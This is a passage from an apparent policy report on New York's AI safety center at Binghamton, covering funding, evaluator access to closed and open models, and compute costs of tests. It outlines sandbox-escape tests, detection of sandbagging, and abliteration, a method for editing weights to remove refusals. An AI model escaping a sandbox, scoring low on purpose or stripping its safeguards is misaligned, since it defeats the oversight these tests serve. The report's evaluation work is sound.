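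The co-directors' examples are mostly about methods. Wing wants new techniques to detect when swarms of agents acting without human control are going to do harm, and to prevent it. Morrisett mentioned better ways to evaluate companies' safeguards and ways to keep agents from escaping their sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test them.

Research of this kind could help regulators a great deal, though not always quickly. Researchers studying sandboxes might give an agent a routine programming task inside a sealed network, leave a fake password where the agent could find it, and record whether the agent used it to reach a forbidden server. They would repeat this with different tasks, instructions and obstacles to learn which conditions made an escape more likely. After a year or so, they might publish a reliable test that anyone could use. But a regulator who wants to know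 whether a model released last week is safe needs someone to run such a test right away, record the exact version of the model and report the result.

The web page for Binghamton University's New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research still reflects the January plan. The Center's stated priorities are technical innovations in safety and security, recruiting researchers to Binghamton, and maintaining ties with Empire AI and other campuses. The page has nothing about testing companies' models for the state.

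### What the Center has agreed to do for DIGIT

FingerLakes1.com reported that the Center will work with DIGIT at the state's request. The most specific task anyone has described is reviewing the safety frameworks that large developers must publish from January. Hell Gate reported that the Center's researchers will assess the frameworks, but Politico, as quoted in Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026), reported only that Hochul's office hopes they will. Politico's version fits the law better, since the RAISE Act gives the Center no role.

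A framework review would mostly involve careful reading, which doesn't require a supercomputer. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards once a model can give "significant help" to someone making a biological weapon. A reviewer would ask how the company measures significant help, whether its test could miss a capable model, and who decides when the evidence is unclear. Testers could then test the safeguards in the released product. Because the frameworks are public, the Center's researchers could do all of this without DIGIT's permission.

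DIGIT could help by sharing developers' confidential risk summaries, so that researchers would know which dangers to look for. But sharing them with 80 people at universities around the state, rather than a few employees in one office, would at least require written rules on who could read them.

Public descriptions of the Center mention no contract with DIGIT and no deadline or budget for answering its requests. If the arrangement depends on goodwill, DIGIT could ignore the Center's findings and the Center could turn down DIGIT's requests. A short written agreement would fix much of this. It could specify how many tests DIGIT may request each year, how soon the Center must answer, who pays, and whether the researchers may publish results the state dislikes.

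### Criticism and early results

Some of the first objections came from Binghamton students commenting on the university's Instagram post in January. According to Pipe Dream, the student newspaper, some said the university should prioritize matters that affect student life, such as campus dining. The university replied that it was not building a data center and that the project would have "no impact on local resources". This answered a worry about electricity and water, but not the complaint about priorities. Most of the operating money comes from donors who gave it for this purpose, which is a stronger answer to that complaint.

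A Hell Gate headline raised the broader problem of whether New York can both rein in AI and profit from it. The state wants to do both. Empire AI began as an economic development project, and the January announcement promised to attract AI talent to New York. Secunda answers that the two goals support each other, because people will not get the full benefit of AI until they have good reason to trust it. That is plausible over the long run, but the goals could still conflict in the short run if a test goes badly for a company that is about to open a large office in Manhattan.

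Hochul also oversold the hardware when she said the researchers would have "the highest computing power anywhere outside the private sector". Frontier, a federal supercomputer in Tennessee, has more than 37,000 GPUs, while Empire AI has 480. The error matters little for most evaluations, but it may lead the public to expect too much of the Center.

The Center has announced no test results. Binghamton University's *Press Releases from the Center of AI Responsibility and Research* lists two announcements from the governor, the university's story about the gift, and a report on a conference. The university's *Fall Summit* describes that conference as an invitation-only summit on November 12–14, where researchers met government and industry partners to plan collaborations. In a headline carried by Targeted News Service, the university said experts had gathered "to sharpen focus" for the Center.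 Since the Center was still settling its focus in mid-November, it is unlikely to have tested much by January 1, and it would be unfair to judge it on results yet.

### What $55 million buys

The gift fills a gap in Empire AI's own funding, which is nearly all for buildings and machines. Binghamton University describes the donors' $30 million as operating money for the Center's leaders, researchers and activities. The other $25 million is for a building and equipment, so it cannot be used for testers' salaries.

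The $55 million in capital money also looks less than certain. In January, SUNY described it as an investment accompanying the gift, but according to the university's page it is "proposed," and Binghamton is still advocating for the state funds to build a permanent home. In November, FingerLakes1.com also mentioned state operating support but gave no amount. If that support is large, the Center could afford more people than estimated below.

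The number of evaluators that $30 million would pay for depends on how long the money has to last and what each person costs. The table uses three assumed annual costs per person, not the Center's pay rates. Each cost includes salary, benefits and a share of office expenses. The last two columns assume that a third of the money goes to directors, students, events and other research. All figures are rounded down.

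| Yearly cost per evaluator | All $30 million over 5 years | All $30 million over 10 years | Two-thirds over 5 years | Two-thirds over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 30 people | 15 people | 20 people | 10 people |
| $300,000 | 20 people | 10 people | 13 people | 6 people |
| $400,000 | 15 people | 7 people | 10 people | 5 people |

A team of about ten to fifteen seems realistic for the first five years, if the Center chooses to fund one. It could test several models a year in some depth, but it could not cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and consumer harms for every major release. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers more than the highest rate in the table, so the Center would have to attract people who care about public work or want an academic career.

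The same $30 million, spread evenly over 80 researchers for five years, comes to $75,000 a year each. This might pay for a graduate student or part of a professor's summer salary. It would support a good deal of research, but it would not free many professors from teaching long enough to run a testing program.

### A network of professors or a standing team

Eighty researchers who each gave the Center half a day a week would supply as much labor as eight full-time employees. They would get less testing done, however, because each would have to return to a half-finished job every week and coordinate with colleagues on other campuses.

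The difference would be clearest when a developer released an important model. A standing team would already have an account with the company, software that could send thousands of test questions, and results from earlier models for comparison. It could start the same day and have first results within a week or two. A network of universities would first have to find out who was free, and during final exams there might be no one. The universities might also need agreements with one another about money, data and legal responsibility.

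Academic careers add a problem that extra money would not solve. Professors and graduate students advance by publishing something new. The first paper to show that a safeguard fails may make a student's reputation, but running the same test on the next nine models probably will not. Regulators need the same test repeated so they can see whether models are becoming more dangerous and whether a company's safeguards got worse after an update. Postdoctoral researchers, whom the Center also plans to recruit, usually leave after two or three years and take their knowledge of the test software with them.

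A network does have one large advantage, which is its range of expertise. A team of twelve could hardly include specialists in virology, chip security, formal verification, child psychology and the behavior of groups of agents. Without a virologist, a team might write biology questions that sound alarming but test only what is in a good textbook. With 80 researchers, the Center could have one expert write the questions, another check the grading, and a third explain a strange result. Each might spend only a few days a year on this work.

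The best use of the gift would therefore be a small permanent staff at Binghamton, mainly software engineers and experienced evaluators, with the professors designing tests and reviewing results. The staff would maintain the software, repeat established tests on new models and answer requests from DIGIT. The state could hire a private evaluator for urgent work that the staff couldn't handle. The university's recruitment plans mention faculty, researchers, postdoctoral fellows and graduate students, and "researchers" could include these employees. The Center's first advertisements for permanent jobs will give a better idea of whether it plans to hire them.

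## Getting access to the model

A closed model runs only on servers that its developer or a partner controls, so free GPUs in Buffalo don't help the Center get access to it. New York has no power to compel access, and what the Center can learn about such a model depends mostly on what the developer agrees to provide.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three groups. With black-box access, testers see only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal measurements or the ability to retrain the model. White-box access exposes nearly all of the model's inner workings.

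### Testing on the developer's servers

The simplest way to test an AI model is to buy a subscription to the public product. This is the right approach for learning how a chatbot responds to a suicidal user. It is nearly useless for checking a developer's claim that its model can't write a working exploit (a program that uses a software flaw to take over a computer) for a modern web browser, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have written one. Limits on the number of requests may also leave testers with too few attempts for a sound result, and testing can't start until the model is already on sale.

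An ordinary API account lets software send the model thousands of requests and connect it to tools such as a code editor. Testers could give the model a vulnerable copy of a browser and let it work for hours. But the developer's filters usually still apply, and the developer may suspend the account if testers keep asking for attack code.

A developer can switch off the filters for testers it trusts, or give them a "helpful-only" version of the model, which was never trained to refuse. It can also show them the model's written reasoning. If the model identified the browser's flaw in its reasoning and then refused to continue, testers would know that the low score didn't reflect a lack of ability. They would still see replies only to the questions they thought to ask, so they could easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular phrase sets off.

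Rare behavior is hard to find this way. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 attempts, testers need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Some developers have let outsiders see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each fragment of text. Testers can add these up to get the logarithm of a whole reply's probability, without waiting for the model to produce that reply. The method works only for replies that testers write down in advance. For questions with a few fixed answers, it gives a more precise score from fewer runs.

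Fine-tuning access lets testers retrain a copy of the model through the API. They might upload several hundred worked examples of browser exploits, have the developer's servers adjust the weights, and repeat the test. A large jump in the score would suggest that the original model already had most of the ability, although the examples could also have taught it the skill. Testers could partly address this by training on one kind of flaw and testing on another.

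A developer could also let testers work with the weights on its premises, or through an interface that returns internal measurements without releasing the weights. Testers could then examine activations (the numbers a model computes while producing a reply) and gradients (which show how small changes would alter the reply). Charnock and colleagues reported that outside evaluators had used these methods on open models but not on closed ones. Testers would still have to rely on the developer's machines and trust its word that these were the weights it planned to release.

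In all of these arrangements, Empire AI would do only supporting work, such as grading replies, and a much smaller computer could often do the same. For closed models, a better agreement with the developer would help the Center more than additional GPUs would.

### Which version the testers reach

Researchers who test a model through an API may be testing a different system from the one the public uses. A chat product adds its own standing instructions, search tools and filters to the model, and an API account may come with none of them. The company can also change either version after the test. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change substantially in the weeks before release, so even a careful pre-release test may be of a version the public never gets.

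The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) handled this problem well in its July 2026 *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, which compared an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai with several closed American models. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the leading American models without their outer layer of filters, to measure the most they could do. For the safeguard tests, it used the publicly available configuration. The two sets of tests needed different versions because a capability score measured without those filters doesn't show what an ordinary user could obtain.

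The Center would therefore have to record the exact version and settings of any closed model it tested, and the developer would have to keep that version available for a while, or nobody could repeat the test.

### What testers can do with the weights

Empire AI helps most with open-weight models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran it on cloud servers with Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 GPUs. Empire AI has the right kind of hardware in Buffalo, since Alpha has some H200s and Beta consists of B200s.

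CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's own published results, to rule out mistakes in its setup. It ran a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to customers. It cautioned that tests through Z.ai's API might give different results, especially on safeguards. Testers who run a local copy know which weights they are examining, but they can't test any filters the company adds to its own service.

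When a model runs locally, no data goes back to the developer, and the developer can't change or withdraw the copy, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute. Testers could use confidential questions about weapons without showing them to an outside company. Because the developer never sees the questions, it can't train its next model to pass them.

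Researchers can also look for signs that a model is "sandbagging", or scoring below its real ability. They might instruct it to fail some questions on purpose, record its activations, and train a simple program to tell these deliberate failures from genuine mistakes. They could then use the program to look for the same pattern of activations during a safety test. A match would justify further investigation, though the pattern might only reflect something incidental, such as the wording of the instructions.

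Testers who have the weights can also remove safeguards. In a method called abliteration, they run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. In many models, the difference corresponds to refusing. They then edit the weights to suppress it, and most refusals disappear. Anyone who downloads the model can do the same, so a test of the unaltered version understates the danger.

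CAISI tested GLM-5.2 using prompts alone, not altered versions of the model, and described its safeguard results as a lower bound on misuse. In its tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks but none of ten exploit-writing tasks. The Center could use Empire AI to study how much more help a retrained copy would give, without asking Z.ai for an account.

Evaluators can also do this without the state's supercomputer. CAISI used cloud servers, and Irregular, a private evaluator, ran its own copy of a model with 2.8 trillion weights for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Empire AI would mainly save the Center the rental cost, which could be considerable for experiments that involve retraining.

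### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models are several months behind the best closed ones. The table compares estimates from CAISI and AISI with those in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and in *How far behind are open models?*, which analyzes 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The CAISI figures come from the release dates of the closed models that GLM-5.2 roughly matched.

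| Source | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
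| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between the last two rows suggests that public benchmarks overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because the models' training data included the questions or similar ones. CAISI found a similar gap. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a software test that CAISI wrote, the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

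Measuring the gap in months can also understate a large difference in ability when closed models have just improved sharply. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, against 41 real browser flaws. It never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

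The Center can therefore use open models to develop methods and to study abilities that closed models had earlier in the year, but not to check a closed model's safeguards. For example, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and the Center can't learn anything about the American models' failures from GLM-5.2's.

Z.ai may also have no duty under the RAISE Act to publish a safety framework for the Center to check. According to CAISI, the company had $105 million in revenue in 2025 and had doubled its revenue every year since 2022. One more doubling would leave it far below the $500 million threshold for a large frontier developer, unless affiliates made up the difference. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are well above the threshold, but they don't release the weights of their best models.

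### The argument over deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a sound audit needs more than API access. A model accepts an almost unlimited number of inputs, so a failed search for dangerous behavior is weak evidence that the behavior is absent. Testers with access to the model's gradients can calculate which changes to a request would make a dangerous reply more likely, while API users have to guess. Charnock and colleagues report that later experiments on open models found harmful behavior that prompting had missed. Stephen Casper is an author of both papers, so the second is not an independent endorsement of the first, but the experiments it cites are still evidence.

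*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favorable to black-box tests. It treats them as the minimum for an informative audit and points out that they show how a system would behave in practice, whatever its internal design. It leaves open the question of when an audit requires more than black-box tests.

The access testers need probably depends on the claim they are testing. If a company says its product refuses requests for exploits, the product's replies are the best evidence. If the company says the model is *unable* to write an exploit, a few thousand failed prompts won't prove it, and testers need fine-tuning or internal access to make a serious attempt at getting one.

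Evaluators also need enough time with the model. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations, but Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. With one to three weeks, evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses. Even 20 business days would be tight for the Center, because a professor who spent half a day a week on an evaluation would get only four sessions.

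Developers have reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out parts of a closed model's design, which companies regard as a trade secret. A list of ways around a model's filters would be valuable to criminals. Evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another, and it would be hard to reassure developers that a network of more than 80 academics would not do so. Supervising outsiders also takes time from staff who may be busy preparing a release.

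Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms. They consider grey-box access "clearly within reach" for frontier developers. That seems right, since developers have already offered outsiders fine-tuning and log-probabilities. Putting a copy of the weights on an outside machine is much harder to justify, because no company can recall a stolen copy. Few developers would put their most valuable asset on a computer shared by hundreds of academic projects.

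Confidentiality agreements would also cause trouble for the Center, because its professors want to publish and the state's public records law covers Binghamton. An agreement that let a company veto publication would remove much of the benefit of having a university do the testing.

### Terms of service and protection for good-faith testing

Testers without a special agreement work under the terms that apply to other customers. These commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, reverse-engineer the model or train a competing model on its outputs. A safety test may bypass safeguards on purpose to find out whether it can be done. The most likely penalty is a suspended account, which could end a study halfway through.

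Criminal prosecution is a smaller risk. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids unauthorized access to computers, but the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people who are entitled to information don't violate the act by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. In 2022, the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy concerns security flaws, so it may not cover tests for racial bias or bad medical advice. A company can still close an account or sue for breach of contract.

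In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who follow set rules for testing and for disclosing what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, added a standard form for reporting flaws and a way to alert other companies whose models might share them. The developers' promise would protect researchers from suspension, but it wouldn't give them deeper access to a model.

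New York's legislature could make contract terms unenforceable in the state if they forbid good-faith safety tests, because contracts are mainly a matter of state law. The RAISE Act's exemption for academic research frees universities from the Act's duties but doesn't override a company's terms of service. In a partial precedent from 2003, a New York court granted the attorney general's request to stop the software company Network Associates from using a term that required its consent before customers published reviews or test results. That ruling depended on the term's misleading wording, so it wouldn't block every restriction on testing.

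Open-weight models raise fewer access problems because the developer has no account to suspend. Testers still have to read the license, since custom licenses can limit what users may do with a model. Kimi K3's developer released the model's weights under a custom license, according to TechInformed.

### Who has access now

Federal testers have the best-documented arrangements in the United States. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements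 allow testing in classified settings.

A June 2026 executive order added a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release but gave the government no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finalized the framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. New York therefore can't copy the federal terms. As of August, the framework reportedly didn't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, although CAISI has tested several of them.

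Britain's experience shows how fragile voluntary access can be. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI twice in a month. The administration had dropped its objection by October 11, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If an informal request could interrupt testing by a close ally's national institute, it could surely interrupt testing by a state whose governor is openly fighting the White House over AI law.

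The leading developers have also promised to bring in private auditors. In late September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the president of OpenAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that includes external reviews, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that in early December the six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, but set no date for the auditors to finish. These auditors will work for the companies, but a developer that has given an outside firm deep access to a model will find it harder to tell New York that such access is too dangerous.

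No developer appears to have publicly agreed to give the Center more access than customers get. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* named no such developer in November, though a private arrangement is possible. A company would have some reason to agree, because the RAISE Act requires large developers to report how much outside evaluators helped assess each new model. But it might hesitate because the attorney general could use an unfavorable result as a lead for an investigation.

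In a modest first agreement, the company might give a few named testers an API account that it won't suspend, with filters off for some tests and on for others. It could keep one version of the model available for at least 20 business days and have a fixed period to ask the testers to remove dangerous details before they publish.

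## Working out how much computing a test needs

Beta could run a large test of an open-weight model on one of its four racks in under two days, using about a tenth of a percent of Beta's yearly capacity. The same test of a leading closed model would cost about half a million dollars in API fees and would hardly use Beta. Testers can make both estimates with simple arithmetic before they ask for time on the machine.

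### Fitting the model into memory

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the GPUs that run it. A model with one trillion weights (usually called parameters) takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. Each of Beta's B200 GPUs has about 186 gigabytes, according to Nvidia's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub*, so the weights alone need six of them. Developers often compress weights to half a byte each, usually with little loss of quality, which lets the same model fit on three GPUs.

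One of Alpha's newer servers can barely hold the uncompressed version. Its eight H200 GPUs have a total of 1,128 gigabytes of memory, based on the specifications Arias gives in *Empire AI Getting Started (Alpha, Grace, Beta)*. The older H100 servers have 640 gigabytes each, which is enough for only the compressed version.

The model also needs working memory. It processes text in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word, and it stores some intermediate results for every token to avoid recomputing them. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026) gives the arithmetic for DeepSeek R1, an older Chinese open-weight model. Each of its 61 layers stores 576 one-byte numbers per token, or 35,136 bytes in total. A conversation of 136,000 tokens therefore takes up 4.8 gigabytes. With the model spread over 16 GPUs of Beta's type, LMSYS calculated that each GPU had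 room for about 24 such conversations and could comfortably handle 20. If the conversations grew to a million tokens, each GPU would have room for about three.

This is why developers recommend many more GPUs than the weights require. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights at about half a byte each, so it would fit on eight of Beta's GPUs, but its developer recommends 64 or more, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. A Beta rack has 72. Empire AI can therefore run the largest open-weight models at the recommended scale, but doing so would occupy a quarter of Beta during the test.

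### Estimating the time

Suppose testers give a trillion-weight model 1,000 tasks, such as finding the flaw in a program, and let it try each task ten times. If it generates a million tokens per attempt while it reasons and writes commands, the test requires 1,000 × 10 × 1,000,000, or 10 billion, tokens.

If each GPU generates 1,000 tokens a second, the test takes 10 million GPU-seconds, or about 2,800 GPU-hours (one GPU working for one hour). Beta's 288 GPUs provide 2.52 million GPU-hours a year (288 × 8,760), so the test uses 0.11 percent of Beta's annual capacity. The test would take 39 hours on one rack.

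The speed of 1,000 tokens a second is an illustration, and published measurements vary widely. Nvidia lists a result from MLPerf, an industry speed test, in which 288 GPUs of Beta's type generated 2.09 million tokens a second with DeepSeek R1. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* covers DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model with 1.6 trillion weights. Its best result on Beta's type of GPU was 8,933 tokens a second per GPU, including the tokens the model read. The prompts were eight times as long as the replies, so each GPU generated only about 990 tokens a second. The table applies these speeds to the same 10-billion-token test.

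| Model and workload | Tokens generated per second per GPU | GPU-hours | Share of Beta's year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 1,000 | 2,800 | 0.11% |
| DeepSeek R1, no limit on waiting time (Nvidia) | 7,260 | 380 | 0.015% |
| DeepSeek R1, fast replies (Nvidia) | 3,340 | 830 | 0.03% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 8,000-token prompts (SemiAnalysis) | 990 | 2,800 | 0.11% |
| DeepSeek R1, 128,000-token prompts (LMSYS) | 148 | 18,800 | 0.74% |

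The slowest and fastest rows use the same model but differ in speed by a factor of almost 50, mostly because of how much the model has to read. This matters for agents, which reread a growing history of commands and results at every step, although software can reuse much of the earlier work. In SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Chip Comparison*, which replays real coding sessions, GPUs of Beta's type handled 17,241 tokens a second each, but most of those were old tokens served from memory. Testers should time a few of their own tasks before trusting any published speed.

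Testers also have to choose between efficiency and quick results. At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's most efficient setting, each conversation advanced by 15 tokens a second, so a million-token attempt would take about 18 hours no matter how many GPUs the testers had. With a single conversation running on 16 GPUs, the model wrote 74 tokens a second and would finish in under four hours. But each GPU did less than a two-hundredth as much work as at the efficient setting.

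An agent also needs something to work on, such as a simulated company network, which runs on ordinary processors. Empire AI has 60 suitable nodes, but their processors use the ARM design, while most servers use x86. Arias warns that some software may need to be rebuilt for ARM. If a test uses hundreds of old, deliberately vulnerable programs, rebuilding them could easily take longer than running the test.

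### Closed models, fine-tuning and training

For a closed model, testers pay by the token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $40 per million generated tokens, so 10 billion cost $400,000. Testers also pay for the tokens the agent rereads. If it takes 500 steps per attempt and rereads 100,000 tokens at each step, that comes to 50 million tokens, which cost $10 at the discounted rate of 20 cents per million. Over 10,000 attempts, rereading adds $100,000. The total of $500,000 is more than one evaluator costs for a year, even at the highest rate assumed earlier for the Center's staff.

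By contrast, SemiAnalysis puts the full cost of owning and running a GPU of Beta's type at $2.21 an hour, so the 2,800 GPU-hours for the open-weight model cost about $6,200. The two prices aren't strictly comparable, since Fable is a stronger model and its price also has to cover its development. But a state with a free supercomputer would still have to pay the $500,000.

Fine-tuning an open-weight model takes little time. A common rule is that training takes six operations per weight in use for each training token. Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token (DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion). If the trillion-weight model uses 50 billion, training it on 300 million tokens takes 6 × 50 billion × 300 million, or 9 × 10^19 operations. A B200 can do 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual for training. If it achieves 40 percent of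 that, the job takes 25 GPU-hours.

Memory is the harder part. Ordinary training stores several extra numbers for each weight, for a total of about 16 bytes, so a model with a trillion weights needs 16,000 gigabytes, or 87 GPUs, which is more than one rack holds. A method that uses less memory leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, which takes only a dozen or so GPUs. It is usually good enough to find out whether a model's safeguards are easy to remove.

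Researchers who study a model's internal workings may run out of storage before they run out of GPU time. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, and each passes on 7,168 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a complete record takes 1.3 megabytes per token. Ten thousand replies of 1,000 tokens each would fill 13 terabytes, a small fraction of the roughly 30,000 terabytes of storage that Columbia University lists for Beta. Recording all 10 billion tokens of the example test would fill almost half of that storage, so researchers would have to record only a few layers or points in the text.

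Using gradients to search for dangerous inputs takes more computing. Suppose researchers start with 500 harmful requests and run 500 rounds of search on each. In each round, they test 500 slightly different wordings, each 200 tokens long. The model must process 25 billion tokens, at about two operations per token for each weight in use, which takes about 700 GPU-hours.

Testers may also want to train models from scratch for comparison. To check whether a method can detect a backdoor, they could train two small models that are identical except that one has a backdoor, and see whether the method identifies the one with the backdoor. Two models with 8 billion weights each, trained on 200 billion tokens, would take about 5,300 GPU-hours.

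A comparison model of frontier size would take too long to train on Beta. At the RAISE Act's threshold of 10^26 operations, training would take 28 million GPU-hours, or 11 years using all of Beta. UAlbany's *Empire AI Beta* describes the machine as capable of training trillion-parameter models, and it does have enough memory to do so. But training the example model on a realistic 20 trillion tokens would occupy every GPU for eight months, and a model of the same size that used all its weights for every token would take 13 years.

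| Job | GPU-hours | Share of Beta's year | Practical on Beta? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test an open-weight model, 10 billion tokens | 380–18,800 | 0.015–0.74% | Yes |
| Test a closed model, 10 billion tokens | Few, plus $500,000 in fees | Close to zero | Runs elsewhere |
| Fine-tune on 300 million tokens | 25 | 0.001% | Yes |
| Gradient search on 500 requests | 700 | 0.03% | Yes |
| Train two 8-billion-weight models | 5,300 | 0.2% | Yes |
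| Train the trillion-weight example model | 1.7 million | 66% | Only if other work nearly stops |
| Train a model at the RAISE Act threshold | 28 million | 1,100% | No |

All of these estimates assume the job runs without problems. Crashes, wrong settings and trial runs could easily double them, but doubling wouldn't change any answer in the last column.

### What evaluations have actually cost

Until recently, testing agents was fairly cheap. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each, and averaged about 115,000 tokens. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median cost of about $800 for testing one agent on eight of that project's benchmarks.

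Harder tasks cost more to test. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports the cost of running three frontier models on several software engineering benchmarks. One pass over the cheaper kind cost several hundred dollars, and one pass over a benchmark with longer tasks cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. When the agent has to do machine learning research, testers need GPUs for its experiments even if the agent is a closed model. The benchmark in *ResearchGym* (2026) costs over $300 in API fees plus an estimated $360 in GPU time. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, gives higher figures for some older benchmarks. In MLE-Bench, an agent enters 75 machine learning competitions with 24 hours on a GPU for each, so one pass takes 1,800 GPU-hours. In PaperBench, an agent replicates 20 research papers, which costs about $9,500 per agent.

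This last group gives Empire AI a real use in testing closed models. The model would run on its developer's servers, and the agent's experiments would run on Empire AI's computers in Buffalo.

The computing a test needs rises fastest when testers let agents work for longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly at Britain's AISI, measured this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, with five attempts per task and between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt. They ran the tests once with the model told whether each answer was right and once without. They also used earlier AISI results on cybersecurity tasks, with limits of 50 million and 100 million tokens.

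On very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased the average score by about 12 percentage points. On a set of difficult exam questions, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens also added about 12 points. Going beyond the usual limits added only 0.3 points on medical questions and one of the software benchmarks. On the short cybersecurity tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached 50 million tokens, so even a test that large didn't measure the most they could do.

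If every attempt in the main experiment had used its full allowance, the models would have read and written 329 billion tokens in total. Beta would need about 10,000 GPU-hours to process that many, or 0.4 percent of its annual capacity, if an open-weight model ran at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's best speed. Very long histories could multiply that several times, but it would still be a manageable request for one of the most thorough public studies of its kind.

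AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Giving the best models 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million raised the length of the cybersecurity tasks they could usually complete from about 2 hours to about 14. A state that tested with the smaller limit would badly underestimate the danger these models pose.

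A test of 100 week-long tasks, with ten attempts at each and a billion tokens per attempt, would take about 31,000 GPU-hours at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's best speed, or 1.2 percent of the GPU-hours Beta has in a year. The same test on Fable 5.2 would cost about $1 million in fees, even if 98 percent of the tokens were reread text billed at the lowest price.

Testers can limit the computing a test needs by planning how to spend tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The systems kept improving throughout, but past a certain point, fresh attempts improved results more than continuing the old one. That point varied by system and task, so testers would need a pilot run to find it.

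### Beta next to a developer's computers

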